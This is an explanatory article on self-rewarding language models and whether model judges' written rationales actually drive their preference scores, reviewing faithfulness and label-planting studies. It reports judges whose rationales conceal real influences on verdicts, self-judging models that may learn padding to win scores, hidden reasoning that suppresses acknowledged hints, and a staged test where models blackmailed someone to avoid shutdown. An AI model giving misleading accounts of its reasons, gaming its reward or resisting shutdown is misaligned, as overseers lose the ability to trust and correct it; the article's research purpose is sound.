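# Do a Self-Judging Language Model's Stated Reasons Drive Its Preference Rankings?

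## How a model scores its own answers for training

A self-judging language model scores its own answers, and those scores become its training data. In the best-known version, the model writes several answers to a request, writes a short justification for each, gives each a score, and is then trained to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers therefore don't have to pay people to compare answers. The justifications may produce the scores, so that different reasons would have led to a different ranking, or they may only accompany a ranking the model would have reached anyway. Training uses the ranking in both cases, so a model's improvement under this method is not direct evidence for either possibility.

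### Preference training and model judges

Language models get their basic abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. After this training, a model can continue text but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes giving a large Llama model the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied the name, then continued with text about gambling law and calendar trivia.

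Preference training is one of several kinds of further training that turn such a model into an assistant. In it, the model learns from comparisons between answers. In the classic form, people compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those comparisons, and then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Comparisons are useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can tell which of two replies has the more helpful tone, even though they can't define a helpful tone.

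Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers began to use language models instead of people. A judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Its score or choice is the verdict, and the text it writes in support is the rationale. A widely copied judging prompt, which Lambert reproduces, has the judge compare two answers and give a short explanation before it outputs a letter for the winner or for a tie.

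A language model can rank answers without writing reasons. With earlier models, developers could end the prompt with "The answer is:" and check whether the model gave a higher probability to "A" or to "B". This leaves open what written reasons contribute to the ranking when a model does give them.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the model being trained as its own judge. In the usual arrangement, they objected, the reward model stays frozen while the language model improves. They reasoned that if one model did both jobs, its judging might improve along with its answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of answering requests and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then went through repeated rounds of training, each of which worked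 as follows.

1. A separate model, which stays fixed throughout, writes a new prompt in the style of some example prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to that prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differ.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5. It sees one answer at a time, writes a justification of up to 100 words, and ends with "Score:" and a number.
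4. It evaluates each answer three times, because the scores vary from run to run, and the researchers average the three.
5. The answer with the highest average and the answer with the lowest form a preference pair: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the researchers throw the pair away.
6. The model trains on the pairs and becomes the model for the next round.

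The scale in step 3 is additive. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, a third for answering the basics usefully, a fourth for being clear, direct and well organized, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing extraneous. The model applies these criteria, which the researchers wrote.

Suppose the new prompt is a request for advice on keeping a basil plant alive indoors. The model writes four answers and evaluates each three times, producing twelve rationales and twelve scores.

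| Answer | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light, watering, drainage and pruning | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |
| B: light and watering | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| C: watering and pruning | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| D: "water it every day" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |

A and D form the pair. B and C drop out, and so do all twelve rationales.

A rationale can change an answer's score without changing what the next model learns, because the score has to move far enough to change which answers form the pair. If the third evaluation of A had included a complaint about length that lowered the score from 5 to 4, A's average would be 4.00 and the pair would be the same. If the complaint had lowered the score to 2, A's average would be 3.33 and C would have replaced A.

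Each of the twelve rationales supports the score of a single answer. None of them explains why A is better than D, because A and D never appear together in the model's input during judging. The ranking comes from sorting the average scores. When people describe the model's reasons for preferring A, they are combining rationales written about separate answers.

### From a pair to a changed model

Step 6 uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before the round. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model in training gives to answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the frozen copy. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ shows how much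 more or less likely an answer $y$ has become since the round began. For one pair, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the basil answer A and halves that of D, the loss falls to about 0.626. Only the gap counts. As Lambert points out, the method often lowers the probability of both answers and simply lowers the rejected one further.

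The formula doesn't include the scores, so a pair with averages of 4.33 and 2.67 carries the same weight as a pair with 5 and 1. At this stage, only the fact that A beat D remains from the twelve short arguments and twelve numbers.

The loop improved the model's answers, at least across three versions. With GPT-4 as an outside judge, the second version beat the first in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%, and the third beat the second by a similar margin. The model's judging improved too. On test examples with human rankings, the three versions matched the human ordering of pairs of answers in 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.7% of cases. Average answer length also more than doubled across the three versions, which Yuan and colleagues flag because length is known to correlate with higher quality ratings. The increase could mean that the scores favored length itself, which no criterion in the prompt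 rewards, or that longer answers covered more of the question, which two of the criteria do reward.

### What the training never checks

The preference pairs leave out the rationales, so in this loop a rationale can affect the next model only through the score that follows it. A good rationale and a bad one have the same effect if both end in a 4. The way the model writes rationales can still change between rounds, because training the model's answers also changes the weights it uses to judge. The rise in judging accuracy is one such change, since the later rounds contained no new judging examples. These changes are side effects, because nothing in the later rounds rewards a rationale for being true or for being the actual basis of the score.

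The initial training used 1,630 complete written evaluations, each with a rationale and a score, but the way they were made makes it doubtful that this training took care of the problem. The source dataset contained several answers to each prompt with human rankings, but no scores out of 5 and no justifications. So Yuan and colleagues had an early version of their own model write the evaluations, and they kept an evaluation if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also removed some of the examples with a score of 4, which was far too common.

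This filter checks only whether the scores fall in the right order, so a justification that praised an answer's accuracy could pass even if the answer contained a plain mistake. The filter may also remove bad reasons if they tend to lead to bad scores, but this assumes that the reasons already affect the scores, which is the question at issue. If the scores came from something else, the filter would let good and bad reasons through alike.

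Without the seed examples, the model often failed to follow the scoring format, and when it did follow it, the scores bunched at 4. The resulting ties left only 541 pairs in the first round, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment. The wording of the judging prompt also mattered. Before training on any judging examples, the model agreed with human orderings 65.1% of the time using the additive scale, but only 26.6% using a prompt that described each of the five grades as a separate category. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additive version lets the model break the problem into parts. If the model does this in the rationale, that would be some evidence that the rationale influences the score. However, both prompts asked for brief reasoning before the score, so the comparison shows that the wording of the criteria affects the verdict, but not how.

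### Self-judging in 2025 and 2026

Later work kept the basic idea but changed most of the parts. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the original recipe weak on mathematics, where it is hard to score a whole solution accurately. Their model instead compares candidate next steps two at a time, so its rationale does address a comparison. Each step earns a point for every rival it beats, and the highest- and lowest-scoring steps form the training pair. The seed data has the same gap as before, because it was filtered by verdict. An OpenAI model wrote the judgments and explanations, and the researchers kept those whose verdicts matched a separate scoring model and did not change when the order of the two steps was swapped. Passing the swap test suggests that a verdict is stable, but it is little evidence about the explanation.

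Large developers now use self-judging on tasks that have no answer key. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, describes how the model judges its own answers during training, guided by written rubrics. The developers also train the judging directly by reinforcement learning, which the original loop did not do. The report credits the model's reasoning abilities with making the scores robust, which comes close to assuming that the reasoning affects the score. Small models can also judge themselves. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters wrote its own grading criteria for each subtask and scored itself against them. After some training on verified successes and failures, its average success rate reached 74.84%, compared with 73.10% when a much stronger outside model wrote the criteria and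 gave the scores.

Some methods called "self-rewarding" score answers without stating reasons, so the question about reasons doesn't apply to them. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses the recipe of four answers and one pair almost unchanged, but a different model, gpt-oss-120b, scores the answers.

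When scores are wrong, it matters whether the judge is also the model being trained. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, corrupted some of the scores that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave itself on safety questions, until only 72.1% agreed with an outside evaluator. They then compared ordinary self-judging with a frozen judge. After an identical first update, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points by the third round under self-judging, and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Errors feed back when the judge is trained on its own mistakes. If rationales do influence scores, a bad habit of reasoning could compound in the same way. However, the study measures agreement between scores, so a judge that gave correct scores for irrelevant reasons would still do well on that measure.

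### Why the order of writing matters

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on everything before it, including what the model itself has just written. For a judge that receives a request $x$ and an answer $y$, and writes a rationale $r$ and then a score $s$, the probability of the whole evaluation splits into two factors:

$$P(r, s \mid x, y) = P(r \mid x, y) \times P(s \mid x, y, r)$$

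In the second factor, the model computes the score from an input that includes the rationale. The rationale can influence the score because the self-rewarding prompt puts the rationale first. If the model wrote the score first, the score would depend only on $x$ and $y$.

This does not guarantee that the rationale influences the score. The second factor is still conditioned on the answer $y$, so the model may compute the score directly from the answer and give the rationale almost no weight. In that case, $P(s \mid x, y, r)$ would hardly change if $r$ were different, and the rationale would not drive the score. The rationale and score could still agree perfectly, because the same features of the answer can lead to both a low score and a critical rationale.

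The variation between repeated evaluations also doesn't show whether the rationale drives the score. Answer B in the basil example scored 3, 4 and 3. A more generous rationale may have raised the second score to 4. Or the three rationales may have been similar, with the model assigning nearly equal probabilities to 3 and 4 each time, and the scores differed only because the final token was sampled at random. The training loop averages the three scores, which hides the difference between these cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to hold each rationale fixed and sample the score many times.

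## What it means for a stated reason to drive a score

An experiment could show how much a score depends on its rationale without showing whether the rationale accurately explains the score. A judge's score could depend heavily on a rationale that misdescribes why the answer did well, or the judge could write an accurate rationale that has no effect on the score.

### Influence and accuracy

A rationale drives a score if changing what the rationale says, with the answer held fixed, would change the score. A rationale is faithful if it correctly describes what the score depended on. Researchers use the word "faithful" for both properties, and their definitions can conflict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning if a model's answer stays the same when its reasoning changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?*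 (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) defines a judge's explanation as faithful if, once the evidence in the texts is known, also knowing the explanation doesn't change the probability of the ranking. A judge that writes different rationales on different runs, and ranks according to whichever one it wrote, does well on the 2023 definition and fails the 2026 one.

It's easier to keep influence and accuracy apart. Here are the four combinations, using the request for advice on growing basil indoors.

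| | The rationale is faithful | The rationale is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale drives the score | The rationale points out that daily watering will rot the roots, and the answer gets a 2. Without that sentence the answer would have got a 4. | The answer contains three paragraphs of filler. The rationale calls it thorough, and this praise raises the score from 3 to 4. |
| The rationale does not drive the score | The answer gets a 2 because of the advice to water daily, and the rationale cites that advice. The answer would have got a 2 with any other rationale. | The answer gets a 2 because it has no bullet points. The rationale complains about missing detail, and deleting the complaint changes nothing. |

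Only the bullet-point case is post hoc rationalization, in the sense of a justification fitted to a verdict already settled on other grounds.

In the filler case, the rationale is misleading but still drives the score. People tend to overlook this possibility because they assume that a misleading rationale has no effect. The filler makes the answer longer, and the length makes the judge more likely to write "thorough". Once that word is part of the judge's input, a high score becomes more likely. But the filler doesn't make the answer cover any more of the question. One could object that the rationale is right about the last step, since the score did depend on the praise. However, a reader wants to know which features of the answer earned the score, and would wrongly conclude that coverage did. If the judge is also the model in training, it will learn to write filler, while anyone who checks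 its rationales will find only praise for good coverage.

Length is a convenient example, but length bias may not be a large problem for current judges. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had a length bias below 0.011 on a standard set of comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found more mixed results with answers that researchers had expanded mostly with filler. Three of its five judges leaned towards the padded answers, while Claude leaned slightly against them. All five could recognize a longer answer that was more complete.

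### Two routes from an answer to its score

A feature of an answer can affect the score directly, or it can affect the rationale, which then affects the score. Write $y$ for an answer and $y'$ for a version with one change, such as added filler. Write $r$ and $r'$ for the rationales that the judge produces for the two versions, and $S(y, r)$ for the average score when the judge's input contains answer $y$ followed by rationale $r$. Then

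$$\text{total effect} = S(y', r') - S(y, r)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = S(y', r) - S(y, r)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = S(y, r') - S(y, r)$$

with each difference averaged over many requests. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter shows the judge the padded answer, pastes in the rationale that the judge wrote for the unpadded version, and lets it produce only the score. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter pairs the unpadded answer with the rationale for the padded one.

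These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a general method for splitting an effect between routes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied them to language models answering multiple-choice questions. Research on biased judges often measures only the total effect. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), for example, defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in score between inputs that differ only in surface features, regardless of the route by which those features affect the score.

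Here is an invented example with two judges. Both score padded answers 0.8 points higher than unpadded ones, and neither mentions length. Most of this effect passes through the text of the rationale for Judge P, but none of it does for Judge D, whose scores respond to the padding itself.

| What the judge sees | Judge P | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Unpadded answer with its own rationale | 3.0 | 3.0 |
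| Padded answer with the unpadded answer's rationale | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Unpadded answer with the padded answer's rationale | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Padded answer with its own rationale | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Direct effect of padding | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Indirect effect of padding | 0.6 | 0.0 |

A researcher who checks only whether the rationales mention length would fail both judges by the same margin, because length changes both judges' scores and neither judge's rationales mention it. But the judges need different repairs. Removing unsupported praise before the judge gives its score would eliminate 0.6 points of Judge P's 0.8-point length effect and none of Judge D's.

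The difference can also determine what a self-judging model learns. In the basil example from the previous section, answer A averaged 4.33 and answer C averaged 3.67. If C had been padded, either judge would have raised it to 4.47, making it the preferred answer in the training pair. Pasting in the rationale for the unpadded C would lower Judge P's score for C to 3.87 and make A the preferred answer again. Judge D would still give C 4.47, whatever the rationale.

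The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. For example, a variant of Judge P might mostly ignore praise that doesn't fit the answer, and give the unpadded answer only 3.1 when the padded answer's rationale is pasted in. The direct effect would still be 0.2 and the indirect effect would be 0.1, leaving 0.5 points that appear only when the padding and the praise occur together. It would then be wrong to conclude from the small indirect effect that the rationale hardly matters.

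An indirect effect also requires both that the feature changes the rationale and that the rationale changes the score. Judge D's zero could mean that its rationales don't affect its scores, or that padding doesn't change its rationales, which might still drive the score for other features, such as factual errors. So a clear indirect effect shows that the rationale drives the score to some extent, but a zero for one feature doesn't show that the rationale never does.

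### Writing order and decision order

A rationale written before the score can influence it, but this order is weak evidence that the judge decides after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues make this point about written reasoning in general, and Singh (2026) makes it about judges in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*. After reading the request and the answer, the model may already lean strongly towards a score of 3 before it writes the rationale.

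Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early leanings in five small models answering yes-or-no questions. Each model wrote out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Just before this reasoning began, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and tried to predict the final answer from them with a simple classifier called a probe. A probe score of 0.5 meant guessing, and 1 meant perfect separation of the two answers. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, the probes scored at least 0.988 in every model. On logical deduction, where most of the models did better with written reasoning, the scores ranged from 0.688 to 0.878.

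They also replaced the reasoning itself with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the text. Replacing it with reasoning that argued for the wrong answer had a much larger effect on some tasks, and changed more than half of every model's answers to the anachronism questions. So a model can lean strongly toward an answer early, not need its written reasoning to reach that answer, and still follow the reasoning when it supports a different one. A judge like this would usually write a rationale that agreed with its first leaning, and the rationale's influence would be visible only if someone replaced it with a different one.

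Cox and colleagues then added the "yes" direction found by their probe to a model's activations while it wrote. In one case the model then stated that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and changed its answer to match. Since the intervention continued through the answer, the false premise may have caused the new answer or merely accompanied it. In other cases the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which is better evidence that the intervention changed the answer directly rather than through the text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar intervention on decisions about whether to use a software tool. When the intervention reversed a decision, the model often justified the new one in its reasoning.

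Models don't always lean toward an answer before they reason. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that two large models often had their answer to easy recall questions almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable much more gradually as the reasoning went on. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision hardly better than one that used only the input text (0.664 against 0.631). After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Scoring a short answer about basil may be more like recall, and scoring a long proof more like graduate-level science, so results from one kind of judging may not hold for the other.

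A probe can also detect an answer that the model hasn't settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed a model just before it named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the eventual answer did little better than chance. Part of what looks like an early decision may therefore be preparation for the next word. They found the reverse with a different model, task and probe, so this doesn't explain away the other results. Still, a successful probe isn't enough to establish when a model made its decision without further checks.

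Many current judges are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before the visible response. This adds a third text. The judge writes hidden reasoning $h$, then a rationale $r$, then a score $s$, and the probability of the whole evaluation becomes

$$P(h, r, s \mid x, y) = P(h \mid x, y) \times P(r \mid x, y, h) \times P(s \mid x, y, h, r)$$

If an experimenter swaps only the visible rationale, the "direct" effect now includes everything that passes through the hidden reasoning $h$. Judge D might argue there that the padded answer is thorough, and its score might depend entirely on that argument and not on the visible rationale. To detect this, the experimenter would have to swap the hidden text too, which is impossible if the developer doesn't provide access to it.

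A model's hidden reasoning and its visible answer can also differ in accuracy. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to an answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning and 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their output. A more mundane explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of what came before it. For a judge, the practical result is the same, because people read the visible rationale.

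### Tests of written reasoning since 2023

The best-known early test of accuracy comes from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young describes their method, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These features changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the written explanations never mentioned them, so the explanations were at least incomplete. The experiments didn't show whether the explanations affected the answers, since a suggested answer could have changed which arguments a model wrote down, and those arguments could have changed its answer.

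Lanham and colleagues tested influence the same year by editing the reasoning. They took a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and made four kinds of change:

- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They reworded it.

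In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edited text clearly drove this answer, because the question still contained the right figure and 7.2% was still an option.

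The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement in accuracy, and reworded reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the benefit seemed to come from the content of the reasoning. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks, possibly because they could answer without it. If this holds for judging, a more capable judge could write better rationales and depend on them less.

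Later studies tested how accurately reasoning models state their reasons. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed rationale may not be a true one. In Young's own study, the rates for 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the type of training predicted the rate better than model size did. When he classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so these percentages are approximate.

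These experiments all planted something in the prompt, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used ordinary questions in reversed pairs. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 4,834 pairs, the share with this kind of systematic contradiction ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

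Arcuschin and colleagues call this post hoc rationalization, but they acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then produce the answer. In that case the reasoning would be inconsistent but would still influence the answer, much like the praise for the padded answer. They found traces of the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning began, which favors their interpretation. But the anachronism questions showed that a model can lean toward an answer early and still be influenced by the reasoning it then writes.

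Of these studies, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to judging. It tested seven models on decisions about job candidates, loan applications and university admissions, varying one attribute of an application at a time. Adding a sentence about an applicant's religion reversed one of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, membership of a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points, and where the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. A judge could treat an answer's length in the same way, calling the same content "focused" in one version and "thin" in another. Whether the framing of the debt ratio helped produce the decision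 is again a separate question. Studies that insert cues into judges' inputs, such as *The Silent Judge* (2025), similarly check whether the judge acknowledges the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava combined the two kinds of test. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and found, as others had, that when the answer changed, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. They then took reasoning written under an unmentioned hint and gave it to the model without the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three of their main models on all three tasks, and for one Llama model it was larger than the direct effect on two of the tasks. Whether a hint acted mostly through the text also depended on the hint, so the contrast between the invented judges P and D is realistic. An answer given away in the prompt's metadata acted mostly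 directly, while a pattern of black squares marking the correct options acted mostly through the text.

They argue from this that a missing mention often reflects an incomplete explanation, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. When they sampled many chains of thought for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% in one model. It hardly rose for the metadata and the black squares, so incompleteness can't explain every missing mention. The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable. With a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, it raised many false alarms and missed most real mentions, so some of the reasoning they counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

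In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by hand-picking 40 chains of thought in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the first sentence of each into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they moved more text. The hint's effect was spread across many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that reasoning can influence an answer and still be misleading, though it comes from one model and from cases chosen because the hint worked.

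A stated reason can also have little effect on a decision. In the same study, four models faced a staged scenario in which they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and some wrote that their survival took precedence over ethics. Removing such statements and preventing them from reappearing made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a cue to the prompt sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, as one would expect if the cue mostly influenced the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

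### What each kind of test can establish

Applied to a judge, these methods answer different questions, and a result from one can't stand in for a result from another.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change a feature of the answer and compare scores | The total effect of that feature | Which route the effect takes, and whether the rationale is accurate |
| Check whether the rationale mentions a feature known to affect the score | Whether the rationale leaves out something that mattered | Whether the rationale drives the score |
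| Delete or shorten the rationale | Whether the judge needs the text to reach its score | Whether a different rationale would change the score |
| Insert a mistake or an opposing argument | Whether the score can follow the text | How often the judge's own rationales make a difference |
| Swap rationales between two versions of an answer | How one feature's effect divides between the two routes | Whether the rationale drives the score on other matters |
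| Predict the score from activations before the rationale | Whether the judge has an early leaning | Whether the leaning is settled, and whether the text could overturn it |

Editing and swapping share the weakness that the judge may treat foreign text differently from its own. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from another context had small and unstable effects on a model's decisions, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced in context had larger effects. A swapped rationale might, for example, praise a fourth paragraph when the answer has only three. So if a pasted rationale has no effect, the mismatch may be the reason.

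The evidence also comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, where a model can compute the right option before it writes anything. A score out of 5 for a piece of advice has no fixed answer, so the rationale might influence the score more. But a self-judging model scores text it has just written, and may be strongly biased toward a score before it starts the rationale. The swap test would work on such a model unchanged. The original loop suits this test well because the rationale is short, comes before the score, and follows no hidden reasoning.

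## Experiments that plant irrelevant labels

To look for omissions in a judge's rationales, researchers can add something to its input that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a note about when an answer was written. If the note changes the verdict, an accurate rationale would mention it. Two studies with some researchers in common applied this test to model judges.

### Swapping labels on fixed answers

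*The Silent Judge* used 100 pairs of texts from each of two collections. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. LitBench contains short stories that people wrote in response to prompts. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, had to pick the better text in each pair and give a brief reason.

For each pair, the prompt shows both texts and then adds two lines, one dating the first text to 2025 and the other dating the second to 1950. Another version of the prompt swaps only the dates. A judge that ignores the dates picks the same text both times. If it picks whichever text is labeled 2025, the label has determined the verdict. The researchers turned off random sampling, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a changed verdict. Other labels attributed the texts to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

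The study reports two measures. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the label. The verdict shift rate is supposed to be the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap places, but the published figures are a slightly different quantity. They come from subtracting one selection rate from another:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first text wins} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first text wins} \mid \text{old, new}) = f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}$$

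Here $f_{\text{new}}$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the text labeled "new" both times, and $f_{\text{old}}$ is the share in which it picks the text labeled "old" both times. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the newer date and in 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of verdicts that changed is at least 30%.

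On ELI5, GPT-4o also favored answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unknown source by 18 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash favored stories attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model by 22 points. Both judges' rationales cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none gave the label as a reason.

Chance may explain some of the smaller shifts, but it can't explain the 30-point one. Gemini's preference for newer stories was 4 points. If exactly four verdicts changed, they would all go the same way by luck one time in eight.

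### Influence without mention, and mention without influence

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six judges and six kinds of label, again with 100 pairs from each collection. The new labels described the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in the two papers, so the second probably doesn't independently confirm the first for that model. The results for the other judges add more variety.

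| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift, in points | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 toward newer | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Date | 29 toward newer | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Explanations | Date | 32 toward newer | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Education | 74 toward educated | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Explanations | Ethnicity | 3 toward white | 46% |
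| GPT-4o | Stories | Gender | 2 toward female | 0% |

A shift of 71 points means that Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story depended on the date label in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. Its rationales never mentioned a date, so anyone who read only the rationales would have concluded that dates played no part.

Qwen3-235B shows the opposite mismatch on ethnicity. Almost half of its rationales for the factual questions mentioned the label, but the label hardly moved its choices overall. The small shift rules out a consistent preference, but the label may still have affected individual verdicts, because opposite changes cancel. A judge that followed the "Black" label in 20 pairs and the "white" label in 23 would also show a shift of 3 points, despite having changed 43 verdicts. Some of the mentions may not be reasons either, because Marioriyad and colleagues count any explicit reference to the label,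 even a statement that the author's ethnicity is irrelevant. *The Silent Judge* counts only references that give the label as a reason.

Qwen's two results for date labels are better evidence that how often rationales mention a label doesn't track its influence on verdicts. The date labels shifted Qwen's verdicts by about the same amount on explanations and stories, but 57% of its rationales mentioned them on explanations and only 5% on stories. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was larger on stories than on explanations (about 23 points against 18), but fewer rationales mentioned the labels (2% against 10%). A researcher who used mentions to estimate influence would have wrongly concluded that the labels had less effect on stories.

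When both measures are well above zero, they also don't show how often the rationales for changed verdicts mention the label. The acknowledgment rate covers every rationale, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. Qwen's 57% might come mostly from pairs where it would have picked the same answer anyway, in which case many of the rationales for changed verdicts would not mention the label. Claude's zero doesn't have this problem, because it means that no rationale mentions the label, including those for changed verdicts.

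Some of these labels are arguably relevant. A 1950 explanation of how vaccines work is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right. A sensible judge might consider either fact, but we would then expect it to say so, and GPT-4o never did. Relevance also does little to explain the results for short stories, where the date is poor evidence of quality and Claude's shift was largest.

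### The choice came before the reason

Both studies had the judge return two fields, the number of the better text and then the reason. Because each verdict came first, its rationale could not have driven it. Gemini-2.5-Flash can do hidden reasoning before it responds, and *The Silent Judge* doesn't report whether it did, but the visible reason would still have come after the verdict. The experiments show that judges can give inaccurate accounts of choices they have already made, but they can't show whether a rationale written first would have affected the choice.

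The self-rewarding prompt uses the opposite order, with the rationale before the score. If researchers repeated the label test in that order, the date could affect the score directly, as padding did for the invented Judge D, or through words such as "fresh" or "engaging" in the rationale, as it would for Judge P. Writing about the story first could also weaken the date's effect. Reversing the two fields would be easy, but it would be informative only if combined with the rationale swaps described in the previous section.

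A self-judging model also doesn't normally see such labels. In the original loop, the judge sees a request and one answer, with no author or date. The labels stand in for other features that shouldn't affect the score but may, such as length or a confident tone. They are convenient because the experimenter can change them without changing the answer. Changing an answer's tone usually changes some of its content too, which makes it harder to say that a shift in the score was unjustified.

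### Labels in newer judges

All the judges in the two studies date from 2024 or 2025. More recent experiments have found that labels still influence verdicts, but none of those discussed here measured how often the rationales mention the labels.

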